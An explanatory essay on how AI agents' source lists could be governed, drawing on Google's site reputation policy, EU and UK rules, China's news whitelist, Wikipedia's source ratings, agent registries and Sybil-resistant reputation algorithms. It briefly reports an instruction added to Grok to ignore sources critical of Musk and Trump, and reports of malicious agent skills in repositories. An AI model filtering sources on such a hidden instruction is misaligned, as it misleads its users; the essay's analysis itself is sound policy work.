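Some of the complaints are about more than mistakes. Thomas Höppner, a lawyer for the complainants, says Google launched its own voucher services right after penalising its rivals. If he is right about the timing, Google had a commercial reason to be strict, though it may also have had a sound anti-spam reason.

Other critics think the Commission is helping the wrong publishers. PPC Land's *EU defends big publishers spam revenue while small sites burned* contrasts the inquiry with the lack of help for thousands of small publishers who lost their businesses after changes to Google's algorithm. Large publishers have associations and lawyers. They also have reputations that voucher companies will pay to use, so a rule against this practice mostly affects large publishers.

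### One rule, two effects

Both sides can be right about the policy. Suppose 1,000 sections of news websites carry third-party content, and 300 of them are there to exploit the site's ranking. If Google's reviewers catch 90% of those and wrongly penalise 10% of the other 700, they penalise 270 abusive sections and 70 legitimate ones. The policy removes most of the abuse, but about one penalty in five falls on a publisher that did nothing wrong. The real rates aren't public.

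Google could reduce the errors by penalising only the clearest cases, but it would then miss more spam. It could also make each error less harmful, and it did something like this in Europe in August 2026. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Adjust Its Site Reputation Abuse Policy For EU News Sites* (2026) reported in May that Google had offered the EU changes to avoid a fine. Google announced them on August 28 in its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026). Since August 30, manual actions under the policy have not affected results for people searching in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google may instead separate the section concerned from the rest of the site, so that over time it ranks on its own merits.

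Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, compares demotion to an intervention against a page and separation to the withdrawal of a subsidy. A simplified score makes the difference clearer:

$$\text{score}=q+h-d$$

Here *q* is the section's own score, *h* is what the host site's reputation adds, and *d* is any penalty. Suppose *h* is 20, a manual action subtracts 40 points, and a page needs 60 points to reach the first five results.

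| Section | Own score | With the site's reputation | After demotion | After separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin voucher pages from an outside firm | 45 | 65 | 25 | 45 |
| Good product reviews by freelancers | 65 | 85 | 45 | 65 |

Demotion removes both the reviews and the voucher pages from the first five results, while separation removes only the voucher pages, which needed the newspaper's reputation to rank there. Separation also spares Google from judging why a section exists. But a separated section loses everything it gained from the newspaper's name, which is unfair if the newspaper's editors check the reviews. According to Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024), assessing a section independently is not the same as demoting it, though the distinction may not matter to a publisher that loses half its voucher income.

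Rijo notes that the European change means the same page can rank well in Berlin but not appear in results in Boston. Google also still applies the penalties to searches in Britain, which is outside the EEA. It gave site owners two days' notice and promised mediation for eligible sites that still disagree after asking it to reconsider a penalty, which lets them argue their case to someone other than Google. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*, describes the change as an attempt to settle the Commission's case.

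A registry of approved sources for AI agents would attract the same abuse. If it approved a newspaper's whole domain, the newspaper could rent part of its site to a supplement seller, and agents would treat the seller's claims as coming from an approved source. The registry could approve sections of a site separately, as Google now ranks some sections, but it would have far more assessments to make.

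### Britain's Fair Ranking requirement

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, took a broader approach than the Commission. Its *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, dated June 17, 2026, sets binding general duties for how Google ranks all publishers, a term that covers anyone who puts content on the web. The duties apply to unpaid results shown to people in the UK, including those within AI Overviews and AI Mode.

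Google must use objective and non-discriminatory criteria to rank search results. It may not consider whether a publisher advertises with it, has another commercial arrangement with it, or has exercised legal rights against it. It also can't rank a publisher lower for keeping its content out of Google's AI features. A publisher can therefore stay out of Google's AI answers, as the BBC did with ChatGPT, without risking its place in ordinary search results.

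Google must judge its own products by the same criteria as everyone else's, with a temporary exemption of up to six months for new features. A few businesses asked the CMA to define Google's duty to be "objective" in a way that outsiders could verify, but the CMA declined, saying that the word's ordinary meaning was clear enough (*Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement*, 2026). A ban on favouring advertisers is much easier to enforce than a duty to be objective, because two objective reviewers can still disagree about which of two articles is more relevant.

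The notice period depends on whether publishers can do anything about a change. If they can, Google has to tell them at least 30 business days (about six weeks) ahead. The CMA gives the introduction of the site reputation policy as an example. If a change could shift rankings significantly but publishers can't adapt to it, the minimum is 15 business days, provided Google can explain the change. Everyday adjustments need no notice. Google had argued that longer delays would expose users to spam for longer, and the CMA partly agreed.

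Publishers can tell Google that a change is harming a market they work in. If at least 50 publishers do so within 30 business days of the change, Google must pass the details to the CMA, normally within another 15 business days. Google suggested this threshold. Brands count separately even if one company owns them, so a company with 50 local newspapers could reach the threshold alone. Complaints only about one publisher's position relative to another don't count.

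A publisher that receives a manual action can ask Google to reconsider, and the CMA expects an answer within 14 business days. Only publishers that Google has manually excluded from its index altogether can use an alternative to court for settling disputes. Several publishers wanted independent appeals for other serious losses, but the CMA rejected this. A site that an algorithm ranks very low therefore can't use that process, even though it may lose nearly all its readers, just like an excluded site.

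There is a practical reason for that line. Google makes a limited number of manual decisions, and a person makes each one for a particular reason. Its algorithms rank billions of pages, and half the publishers competing for a position will feel they deserved to rank higher. But the line also gives Google a reason to enforce more of its rules by algorithm, because it then doesn't owe any publisher an individual answer.

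The CMA will rely heavily on an implementation plan and regular reports from Google to check compliance. It first proposed an independent audit, but dropped the idea after Google called it unnecessary. The CMA can still demand information, commission an expert report or open an investigation if it has doubts.

### Which duties would suit an AI agent

The British requirement binds only Google, so it will apply to the AI agents that Google adds to its search service but not to ChatGPT or Claude. Extending its duties to other companies' agents would be fairly simple in some cases and hard in others.

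The ban on considering commercial deals would be the simplest to extend. A developer could promise that licensing deals will never affect a publisher's place in an answer. That would stop deliberate favouritism, but a licensed newspaper might still have an advantage because the agent can read its full articles.

A rule against self-preferencing would matter most for agents that buy things. A company with its own shop or booking service has an obvious incentive to make its assistant favor that service, and the user won't see a results page that lists competitors lower down. The Commission has said that rivals shouldn't have to become Google's business partners to get equal prominence. The same principle would stop a developer from showing only the hotels that have signed up to its booking system.

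Advance notice works well for rules that someone writes down. If xAI had owed publishers 30 business days' notice of changes to Grok's source policy, the instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump would have been a clear breach on the day it went live, whoever added it. But replacing one model with another can also change which outlets an agent prefers, and the developer may not know why. The CMA's definition covers only changes that publishers can act on or that Google can explain, so it would exempt such a change. Developers could still show publishers what had changed by running the same thousand questions through the old and new models and publishing how often each cited the main outlets.

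A right of appeal also works best for written rules. After an appeal, a developer can take a website off a block list, as Google can lift a manual action, but it can't easily reverse a preference spread across a model's parameters. For those preferences, publishers would gain more from regular outside testing like that of Khan and colleagues.

None of these rights helps a source that doesn't know it has a problem. Search King could see its public score fall from 8 to 4, and today's website owners can look up their search traffic in Google's tools. The CMA notice describes a separate requirement of June 3, 2026, that Google give publishers detailed figures on how people engage with their content in its AI search features. An agent's developer could tell a website how often the agent found, opened and cited its pages. The newsletter on drug side effects could then see whether the agent never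 finds it or always discards it after finding it.

These duties shouldn't apply to everyone who sets a source policy. A hospital that limits its staff's agent to four drug references doesn't owe other publishers an explanation, and a person who blocks a tabloid owes it nothing. The case for fair treatment is strongest for default settings that millions of people use without choosing them. Even there, a small developer might struggle to give six weeks' notice of every change, so a threshold based on the number of users would make sense. The CMA similarly limits its requirements to companies with strategic market status.

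### Whether disclosure helps manipulators

Google asked the CMA not to make it reveal the indirect signals it uses to score pages, or anything else that could help people manipulate results. The CMA accepted much of this and says Google needn't publish information that could let people manipulate results or defeat the purpose of a change.

Publishing the criteria agents use to choose sources can help people game them, but how much depends on how hard the criteria are to fake. Suppose agents trust health sites that name a qualified author. Once that is public, a supplement seller can quickly invent a doctor. If agents instead trust sites whose claims have held up for five years, telling the seller does little harm, because the easiest way to qualify is to be accurate for five years. Publishing a criterion like this may even improve sources, since honest publishers learn what to work on.

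The site reputation dispute shows the problem with criteria that are easy to meet on paper. If Google announced that any voucher page produced in-house was safe, honest publishers would know what was allowed, but a spammer could get a publisher to present the spammer's pages as its own. Keeping the criteria secret prevented this, but it also left an honest publisher unable to work out why it was still being punished after it had changed its business.

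Telling a source that it has been penalised is less risky than telling everyone how to avoid detection. Google already notifies site owners, including those it considers spammers, when it takes manual action against them, and still regards the penalties as worthwhile. Spammers can usually discover a penalty anyway by searching for their own pages, while an honest newsletter may never think to check. Advance notice hasn't seriously weakened enforcement either. In 2026 Google warned sites about two months before it began penalising those that hijack a browser's back button, which gave legitimate sites time to remove the offending code.

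Six weeks' notice is far too long for urgent threats, such as a fake copy of a medicines regulator's website. A developer could block the site first and notify its operator afterwards, with a quick appeal in case the site was genuine.

An exemption for manipulation is also easy to abuse, because almost any fact about ranking could help somebody cheat. In Britain, the CMA can demand the information Google withholds and judge whether its reason for withholding it is honest. An AI developer outside the CMA's rules could cite the risk of manipulation to avoid explaining why it had blocked a newspaper, and the newspaper could not check whether the risk was real.

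## Central registries: who could run one and what would bind the operator

A central registry would replace developers' private lists with one public list that many agents consult. A newspaper would have one place to apply for listing and to complain, but the registry could become the dominant list that critics of certification fear. Whether the benefit outweighs the risk depends on who runs the registry and which rules bind them.

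### What one registry could do better

The plainest advantage is cost. Suppose 20 developers each pay reviewers to read 50 articles from every source they use. If they pooled the money, a registry could read 1,000 articles from each source. When a source makes serious errors in 5% of its articles, an estimate of that rate from *n* randomly chosen articles has a standard error (roughly, its typical distance from the truth) of

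$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05\times0.95}{n}},$$

which is 3.1 percentage points for 50 articles and 0.7 for 1,000. A reviewer who reads 50 articles can expect to find two or three errors at this source and five at one that is twice as bad, which is too small a gap to act on. With 1,000 articles, the counts would be about 50 and 100. Pooling doesn't settle what counts as a serious error, though. It only means that one team's view applies everywhere.

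A registry would also be easier to hold responsible. If an agent gives the warfarin patient dangerous advice today, the developer can blame the search engine, which can blame the website. A registry that had approved the website would be an identifiable organization with a record of its audit. American courts might treat its approval as an opinion, as one did with Google's PageRank, so developers should write the registry's duties into a contract.

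A central registry could also respond faster when a source is compromised. Without one, if attackers broke into a drug reference and raised its maximum doses, the danger would last until the slowest developer dropped it. A registry could suspend the reference once for everyone, much as a root store can drop a certificate authority. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) propose a similar power over agents themselves in *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents*. Most of them work at the China Internet Network Information Center, which runs the .cn domain. In their design, a central "Agent Root" approves the registries that list agents and broadcasts a revocation if a registry turns malicious or attackers take it over. Revoking a registry would presumably also cut off the honest agents on it.

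Common standards matter most where mistakes injure people. A patient who asks a hospital's agent and a pharmacy's agent about the same drug might be told two different maximum doses because one agent used an old edition of a drug reference. A registry could require every drug reference it lists to state its country, edition and date of last review. It is much less obvious what a common standard for political news would require.

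### China's list of approved news sources

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), decides which outlets' news other websites may republish. Its August 2025 list has 1,456 outlets, according to the research group China Media Project (2025). The CAC forbids platforms to republish news from any other source, including foreign media and public WeChat accounts, and threatens to punish violations.

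The entry criteria are public but mostly political. The South China Morning Post quotes the CAC as saying that approved outlets uphold "correct political instructions, public opinions and value orientations". The CAC also considers how well run, influential and representative an outlet is. China's *Internet News Information Service Management Regulations*, translated by DigiChina, narrow the field further by letting only news organisations and bodies controlled by a news or propaganda department apply for a licence to gather and distribute news online.

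The CAC dropped Caixin, a respected business news outlet, from its whitelist in 2021. In 2025 it dropped *Sanlian Life Weekly*, a magazine that had recently investigated flooding in Beijing and arrests across regional lines. Lingua Sinica's *Whitelist Wipeout* (2025) reports that both stories later disappeared from Chinese platforms. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the magazine's removal was a punishment. Outsiders learnt of the removal only because journalists at a sister publication compared the new list with the old one. There seems to be no public way to appeal.

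Reuters' *China updates official news sources list to tighten information oversight* (2021) reported that the 2021 list had about four times as many outlets as the 2016 one. All 98 net additions since then are provincial outlets or government platforms. A registry's length is therefore a poor measure of its openness, because an operator can add a hundred official accounts while removing the only magazine that investigates officials.

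For generative AI, China also regulates the sources of training data. Interim measures in force since August 2023 require companies to use data from lawful sources. A 2024 technical document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, tells them to assess each source before collecting from it and to reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. This content includes material that damages the national image, so an archive of 1,000 accurate articles could be rejected because 51 of them offended the government, excluding the other 949 from training as well.

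A defender of registries could fairly reply that the Chinese state built the list to control news, so it is working as intended and hasn't been captured. We therefore can't use China's record to estimate how likely capture is elsewhere, but we can use it to see how little a captured operator would need to do. The CAC stopped everyone else from republishing Caixin's work just by leaving one name out of a new edition of the list, although Caixin can still publish on its own website.

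### Europe's self-declaration

The European Media Freedom Act addresses a different worry, that large online platforms remove journalism too readily. Under Article 18, a news outlet can declare to a platform that it meets certain conditions. The platform must then warn the outlet before removing its content, explain why, and give it 24 hours to reply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines under Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act (EMFA)* (2026). The duty applies to platforms that carry media content and have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

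Under the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the implementation of the declaration functionality* (2026), an outlet that makes a declaration must disclose who owns it, be editorially independent of governments and political parties, and answer to a media regulator or a recognised press council. It must also declare that it doesn't publish AI-generated content without human review or editorial control. The outlet can declare most of this by ticking boxes. It may attach evidence, but the platform shouldn't reject a declaration for lacking it.

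The platform handles the declarations, but the Commission says it should judge them only by the conditions in the law, not by whether the outlet's content breaks the platform's own terms. If the platform rejects an outlet, it should give reasons, and the outlet can go to mediation or an outside dispute body. These are the strongest appeal rights that any of these lists offers.

The guidelines' provisions for checking are weaker. If a platform doubts that an outlet answers to a regulator or press council, it asks that body, whose confirmation settles the matter. The guidelines have no equivalent procedure for doubts about editorial independence. Fact-checkers can report a false declaration, but the platform should then seek confirmation from the regulator or press council. In a country where the government controls both the regulator and the main broadcaster, the government would in effect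 be vouching for its own broadcaster's independence. A small website in a country without a well-developed press council may have nobody to vouch for it.

There is little evidence yet of how well the system works. In February 2026, six months after Article 18 took effect, Digital Watch's *EMFA guidance sets expectations for Big Tech media protections* reported that the European Broadcasting Union was accusing major platforms of delaying compliance.

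AI developers may still want to use the declarations as a ready-made list of European news sources, because the Commission wants platforms to publish them in a machine-readable format that anyone could download. Light checks are acceptable for the declarations' current purpose because a false one gains an outlet little, mainly a warning and a day to respond. But if agents refused to read any outlet without a declaration, the same tick-boxes would determine whether it reached the agents' users at all, even though they don't measure its accuracy.

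### YouTube's health labels

YouTube labels some health videos with information about who made them, and shows approved channels on a special shelf in search results. In 2021, a panel of medical experts convened by the US National Academy of Medicine decided that credible sources should be science-based, objective, transparent and accountable. YouTube turned these principles into rules that rely on existing checks by others. Hospitals and medical schools qualify through accreditation, journals through indexing, and public bodies through government accountability rules. Licensed health professionals can apply as individuals, and an unaccredited organisation can apply if a licensed health professional oversees its videos.

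This takes little work, and YouTube doesn't have to judge medical claims itself. The two-person newsletter on drug side effects could qualify if one of its writers were a licensed pharmacist and it started a channel, but a patients' group with no clinician could not, even if it had kept careful records for twenty years.

But YouTube inherits any mistakes in the checks it borrows. Andrew Wakefield kept his British medical licence until 2010, twelve years after his paper on vaccines and autism. Government bodies are a harder problem because nobody revokes their accreditation. After the CDC changed its page on vaccines and autism in 2025, doctors and public health advocates told CIDRAP News that people could no longer trust the agency (*After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*). Under YouTube's rules as written, the CDC would still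 qualify because it is a government agency.

A later committee, convened by the Council of Medical Specialty Societies, extended the criteria to companies, individuals and nonprofits without accreditation. Its paper, *Identifying Credible Sources of Health Information in Social Media*, describes how the committee limited the involvement of Google and YouTube, which had supported the work. Members could not be current employees of a social media company, and they were not paid. Company representatives attended one session to explain their policies but took no part in the deliberations or drafting. These rules separate the people who write the criteria from the company that applies them, though the company can still apply them badly.

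The committee worried that very strict criteria would silence credible but unusual voices, and that calling one company credible would give it an advantage over its competitors. It therefore proposed requiring sources to meet most of the criteria instead of all, and having platforms recheck sources at set intervals. Requiring most of the criteria is sensible for small organisations, but a source could meet that standard while citing only the studies that support its case, a practice the committee warned about. The committee also accepted that identifying credible sources may not be enough without some assessment of content.

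Someone who thinks a label is wrong can send YouTube feedback marked "#healthinfo", which is closer to a complaint than an appeal. That may be adequate for now, because people can still watch unlabelled videos.

### Wikipedia's perennial sources list

Volunteer editors of the English Wikipedia have kept a public list of disputed sources, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, since 2018. They sort sources into categories from "generally reliable" through "generally unreliable" to "deprecated", which means editors should almost never cite them. A technical blacklist also stops editors from adding links to some sites. Wikipedia's deprecated sources page explains that an editor can start a formal discussion about a source on a public noticeboard, and others then judge whether there is a consensus. The list's introduction describes it as an explanatory essay, not a policy, and adds that consensus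 can change.

The ratings have a practical effect. Baigutanova and colleagues found in 2023 that after editors deprecated or blacklisted a source, the median lifespan of a citation to it fell by more than two-thirds.

The first source that Wikipedia's editors banned was the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, in 2017. Supporters of the ban cited poor fact-checking, sensationalism and fabrication. Opponents said the paper was reliable on some subjects, and *The Times* suggested in an editorial that the editors banned it because they disliked its opinions. The editors confirmed the ban a year later. It applied to the whole paper, although a paper that invents celebrity stories may still report sports results correctly.

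Later decisions rated some sources differently by topic or date, which a registry that gave each source a single score could not do. In 2024 about 120 Wikipedia editors spent two months discussing the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. They rated it generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, including where that conflict overlaps with antisemitism, but generally reliable on other subjects such as American extremism. The ADL said the decision was part of a campaign to delegitimise it, and more than 40 Jewish organisations objected. Editors also rate the technology site CNET by date, accepting what it published before October 2020 and rejecting what it published after it began using AI to write articles.

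Critics point out that nobody knows who most of Wikipedia's editors are or how well they understand a subject. According to the political scientist Sverrir Steinsson, editors who were more sympathetic to conspiracy theories, pseudoscience and conservatism lost disputes over sources, and many left. A community can shift this way without anyone breaking a rule, because each departure makes the next vote easier for the side that stayed. Wikipedia probably became more accurate when believers in pseudoscience left, but the loss of conservatives may have made the remaining editors worse at noticing their own political mistakes.

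### Congress and the volunteers

In August 2025 two Republican committee leaders in the US House of Representatives wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, about organised manipulation of its articles. They asked for the names, internet addresses and activity logs of editors whom Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee had acted against for misconduct (House Oversight Committee, 2025). The foundation said it was reviewing the request (CNN, 2025).

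The committee had grounds for concern, since one of the two reports it cited was about pro-Kremlin attempts to manipulate Wikipedia. The other was by the ADL, whose reliability rating the editors had lowered the year before. The request covered editors accused of misconduct, not everyone who had voted on the ADL. Still, a volunteer might reasonably decide to stay out of the next argument about a powerful organisation.

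Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, criticized the list itself that October. In a letter published in the committee's *Chairman Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Left-Wing Ideological Bias on Wikipedia*, he complained that editors rate CNN and MSNBC as reliable but Fox News as unreliable on politics and science. He also contrasted the top rating of the left-leaning Southern Poverty Law Center with the blacklisting of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Cruz argued that this matters more now because every major language model has trained on Wikipedia. He also asked how Wikipedia categorizes sources, according to the Washington Examiner's *Cruz presses Wikipedia to address concerns ‘systemic bias’ is promoting left-wing ideology*.

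That last question is fair to ask of any registry. The pairs of outlets are no better evidence of bias than NewsGuard's average scores. The Heritage case is also more complicated than Cruz suggested. Wikipedia editors blacklisted Heritage's site after the *Forward*, a Jewish newspaper, reported that Heritage planned to identify and target them. Blocking links that might expose people is a security measure, and recording it beside reliability ratings invites complaints like Cruz's.

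The foundation says it does not intervene in how editors classify sources, so officials can't get a rating changed by pressuring its chief executive. NewsGuard, which makes its own ratings, has no such protection. The volunteers' weak point is their anonymity, which shields them from officials and angry publishers but also stops readers from checking whether an editor has a personal stake in a decision.

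### Registries of agents and tools

Companies and standards groups built several registries for AI agents in 2025 and 2026. Most of them certify agents and services, not the reliability of information.

*Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five registry systems. The MCP Registry lists servers that connect agents to tools and data through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard. Developers sign in through the code-hosting site GitHub to add a server, and must prove control of a company's web domain to list the server under it. An entry for a drug-interaction database would confirm the database's identity but not its reliability. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID helps a company manage its own agents. In the Agent2Agent system, each agent publishes a card describing what it can do. The other two, AGNTCY and NANDA, add cryptographic protection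 against tampering.

These registries still meet a real need. *What–or whom–do you trust?*, from the Data Transfer Initiative (DTI), a nonprofit that works on moving personal data between services, cites reports that 12% to 20% of the skills (add-on instructions for agents) in some repositories are malicious. It also lists newer efforts, including a Google-led directory, the Linux Foundation's Agent Name Service and official digital identities for agents in Estonia. DTI argues that people usually need to trust the company or person behind an agent, rather than the agent itself. Its own registry comes closest to an audit, since it examines a service's identity, privacy policy and security credentials, but those checks don't show whether the service gives accurate information, such as the right dose for a patient.

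If a developer has good security reasons to limit an agent to servers listed in one of these registries, doing so could unintentionally turn the registry into a source policy. IPTC's list of publishers carries the same risk.

### Rules for the operator

The four lists differ a good deal in how far they restrain the people who run them.

| | China's news list | EU declarations | YouTube's health labels | Wikipedia's list |
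|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Public, largely political | Public, set by law | Public, mostly licences and accreditation | Public guideline, applied through debate |
| Reasons for refusal or removal | General at most | Sent to the outlet | None promised | Archived debate |
| Appeal | None apparent | Mediation or outside dispute body | Feedback to YouTube | New debate among editors |
| Scope | News that platforms republish | Content removal by very large platforms | Health videos | Citations in the English Wikipedia |
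| Review of old entries | New edition every few years | When an outlet stops meeting a condition | Experts advised regular checks | When editors reopen a debate |
| Effect of not being listed | Platforms may not republish | Fewer rights before removal | No label, but the video stays up | None, as most sources are unlisted |

Published criteria restrain an operator only if outsiders can apply them and usually get the same answer. Anyone can check whether a newspaper belongs to a press council, but the CAC decides what counts as "correct" orientation. Published reasons for each removal would have spared *Sanlian*'s readers from comparing two long lists. Appeals should go to people the operator neither employs nor appoints, which rules out YouTube's feedback form and, to a lesser degree, another debate among the same editors.

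Narrowing a registry's scope limits the damage if its other safeguards fail. A corrupt registry of drug references is dangerous to patients, but it can't be used to hide a political scandal. The ADL and CNET decisions suggest that each entry should also be narrow, covering a specific subject and period.

Expiry dates force regular renewal, which helps the operator catch a hospital that has lost its accreditation or a website under new owners. They also let the operator drop a source quietly, because declining to renew an entry attracts less attention than removing it. *Sanlian* disappeared this way, between editions. An expired entry should therefore stay in force until the operator renews it or gives reasons for refusing, and a refusal should carry the same right of appeal as a removal.

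Urgent removals need a separate rule. An operator should be able to suspend a hacked drug reference at once, on evidence that outside experts can check. The suspension could lapse after, say, 72 hours unless an independent reviewer confirmed it. Without a time limit, an operator could keep a source suspended indefinitely by calling an ordinary dispute about reliability an emergency.

Finally, agents should be able to switch to a rival list, because even a mediocre one gives developers an alternative when an operator misbehaves. Rivals aren't always better. The Persian Wikipedia, for example, relies heavily on Iranian state media that English Wikipedia's editors reject. Competition can also make certifiers lenient if sources pay the fees, since weak sources will apply wherever the audit is easiest. Charging the developers who use the list avoids most of this problem.

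### A source that accuses the registry

Suppose a three-person investigative site reports that the head of a health-news registry took money from a supplement company whose website the registry had approved. A month later the registry removes the investigative site for never correcting errors in two old articles. The errors are real, and the registry's published criteria require corrections.

Public criteria and written reasons wouldn't protect the site. Almost every small outlet has broken some rule, so an operator who wants to punish one can wait and then enforce the rules against it. A public log of decisions would help more. Suppose it showed that 40 listed outlets had the same lapse and the operator removed only the accuser. A random choice would have picked the accuser 1 time in 40. This wouldn't prove retaliation, because the story may have prompted an honest reader to complain about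 the site, but it would be enough to make an appeal panel ask for the registry's internal messages.

The better safeguard is to have someone else decide the case. An outside panel or a rival registry could take over whenever a source has published a specific accusation against the operator, and the source would stay listed until the ruling. People selling fake cures online would soon learn to accuse the registry of corruption too, so the rule should change only who decides. The panel or rival registry would apply the ordinary criteria and rule within a fortnight, and the emergency power would still cover anything likely to injure people in the meantime.

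If the site had investigated a large platform, Europe's rules would give it some protection. That platform would handle the site's declaration, but it couldn't properly reject it because of the story, and an outside body could review a refusal. Wikipedia's editors would argue about the site in public, and some of the people it had accused would probably take part. In China, *Sanlian*'s experience suggests the site would be left out of the next edition of the list.

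Most sites like this would never have been listed. A site run by three investigative reporters may have no press council to join and no time for an audit, so it would have no listing to lose or decision to appeal. Its story would reach an agent's users only if the agent could read unlisted sources. That is a strong reason not to let any registry exclude sources on questions about people in power, even if hospitals sensibly use one to exclude sources on drug doses.

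A registry's contracts could forbid developers to use its list to filter answers about the registry, its staff or its funders. Agents would sometimes fail to recognise such questions, but anyone could test for that. For example, if a newspaper had reported that the head of the registry took money from a supplement company, a tester could ask an agent about it and check whether it found the story.

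## Decentralized reputation: scoring sources without a central authority

A registry's operator can drop a source that embarrasses it, so some engineers prefer a system without an operator. In a reputation system, a formula computes trust scores from many participants' ratings or links. The main difficulty is fake accounts, which cost almost nothing to create. The best-known defences require someone to choose a few participants for a special role.

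### How EigenTrust works

EigenTrust gives more weight to raters whom others trust, whereas a plain average counts every rater equally. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed the algorithm for file-sharing networks, where attackers were offering fake or infected files.

Each member *j* counts its good downloads from member *i*, subtracts the bad ones, and treats a negative result as zero. It then divides by its total for all members, so that its trust adds up to 1 and nobody gains influence by handing out enormous ratings. The system updates everyone's score repeatedly:

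$$t_i^{(k+1)}=(1-a)\sum_j c_{ji}\,t_j^{(k)}+a\,p_i$$

Here *t*ᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is member *i*'s score after *k* rounds, and *c*ⱼᵢ is the share of *j*'s trust that goes to *i*. The sum runs over all members. Each *p*ᵢ is member *i*'s share of the starting trust. These shares add up to 1 and go only to a few members, often called seeds, whom the designers trust in advance. The constant *a*, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of starting trust in each new score. In a simulated network of 1,000 members, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

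A member's score is the share of time that a wanderer would spend there by following recommendations from member to member, with a probability *a* at each step of jumping back to a seed. PageRank, the Google score that Search King sued over, uses nearly the same calculation on web links, but in its basic version the wanderer jumps to a random page instead of a seed. A system for rating sources could count citations between them, so that a drug reference would score well if well-regarded hospitals and journals cited it.

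In the simplest simulation, uncoordinated attackers made up as much as 70% of the network. With EigenTrust, only about 10% of downloads were fake or faulty, and most of those came from honest members' mistakes.

In another simulation, all the members were honest and always downloaded from the highest scorer available. One member ended up supplying almost everyone, and it was a different member in each run. An agent that always opened the most trusted source could likewise let a source dominate because of a lucky early lead. Kamvar and colleagues solved this by having members choose in proportion to scores and reserving 10% of choices for members with a score of zero. A similar rule would occasionally lead agents to read the two-person newsletter on drug side effects.

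Judging information is harder than judging shared files, though, because readers usually can't tell whether a drug warning is true as they can tell whether a downloaded song plays. EigenTrust also assumes that members who supply good files give honest ratings, but an excellent medical journal may still be a poor judge of newspapers.

### Ninety fake ratings for five dollars

Suppose ten honest people rate a source and their ratings average 20 out of 100. Its owner then adds ninety fake ratings of 100. The new average is

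$$\frac{10\times20+90\times100}{100}=92.$$

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of filing a rating in a public registry of AI agents. The median cost on the Ethereum blockchain was $0.055, so ninety ratings would cost about $5. Using the median rating instead of the average would make small attacks less effective, but eleven fake ratings, costing about 60 cents in total, would outnumber ten honest ones and could set the median.

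In a Sybil attack, someone manipulates a system by creating many false identities. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) proved that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions. Making every new account solve a computing puzzle doesn't reliably prevent them, because an attacker with a thousand times the computing power of the weakest honest member can solve a thousand puzzles at once. Unless the system tests all accounts at the same moment, even a slow computer can pass for one identity after another.

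Asking existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem either. If each newcomer needs three members to vouch for it, three dishonest members can admit as many fakes as they like.

Douceur points out that systems that seem to have no central authority often depend on a hidden one, such as the body that allocates internet addresses. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, trusted certification is the only approach that could eliminate the attack, but ensuring that each person gets only one identity requires manual or in-person checks. An authority that only verified that raters were real people would have less power than one that decided which sources were reliable, but it could still shut out people who lack the right documents.

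*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that no symmetric reputation function that distinguishes between members can fully resist Sybil attacks. A function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings, so that renaming the members would change nobody's score. Plain averages and basic PageRank are both symmetric. An attacker can copy every account and rating in the network, and a symmetric function will give the fake version of the most trusted member the same score as the real one.

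*Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* (Hopcroft and Sheldon, 2008) explains that a system fails this standard if any member can use Sybils to improve its rank at all. A symmetric system might therefore fail the standard and still be hard to manipulate. But to meet it, a system has to treat some members differently from others, and seeds are one way to do that.

### What seeds can and can't do

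With seeds, a group of fake accounts has no trust of its own and can only get it from honest members who make mistakes. Suppose every honest member gives the group a share *ε* of its trust, and the fakes pass everything they receive to one another. The group's share *s* of all trust then satisfies

$$s=(1-a)\big[s+\varepsilon(1-s)\big],\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{(1-a)\,\varepsilon}{a+(1-a)\,\varepsilon}.$$

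If honest members place 1% of their trust in fake accounts and *a* is 0.15, a typical value, the fakes hold about 5.4% of all trust. The number of fake accounts doesn't appear in the formula, so ninety thousand fakes would hold no more trust than ninety. If the system instead spread the starting trust equally over all accounts, and 90% of them were fake, the fakes would hold at least 90%.

But seeds don't remove the incentive to cheat. The group's share is more than five times what honest members gave it, because trust circulates inside the group before it leaks out. An attacker who already has some real trust can exploit this with a single accomplice if the two link only to each other. Hopcroft and Sheldon note that this trick often triples or quadruples a page's PageRank. *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* (Traupman, 2007) found that 50 Sybils more than doubled an attacker's EigenTrust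 score in a simulated market.

Hopcroft and Sheldon propose scoring a page by the chance that the wanderer reaches it before jumping, instead of by how often the wanderer visits. A page's own links affect only where the wanderer goes after arriving, so changing them can no longer raise the page's score.

Raising *a* to 0.5 also cuts the fakes' share, to about 1%, but it makes the system more centralized. The wanderer completes three steps without jumping back to a seed only 12.5% of the time, compared with 61% before, so scores largely reflect the opinions of the seeds and their immediate neighbours.

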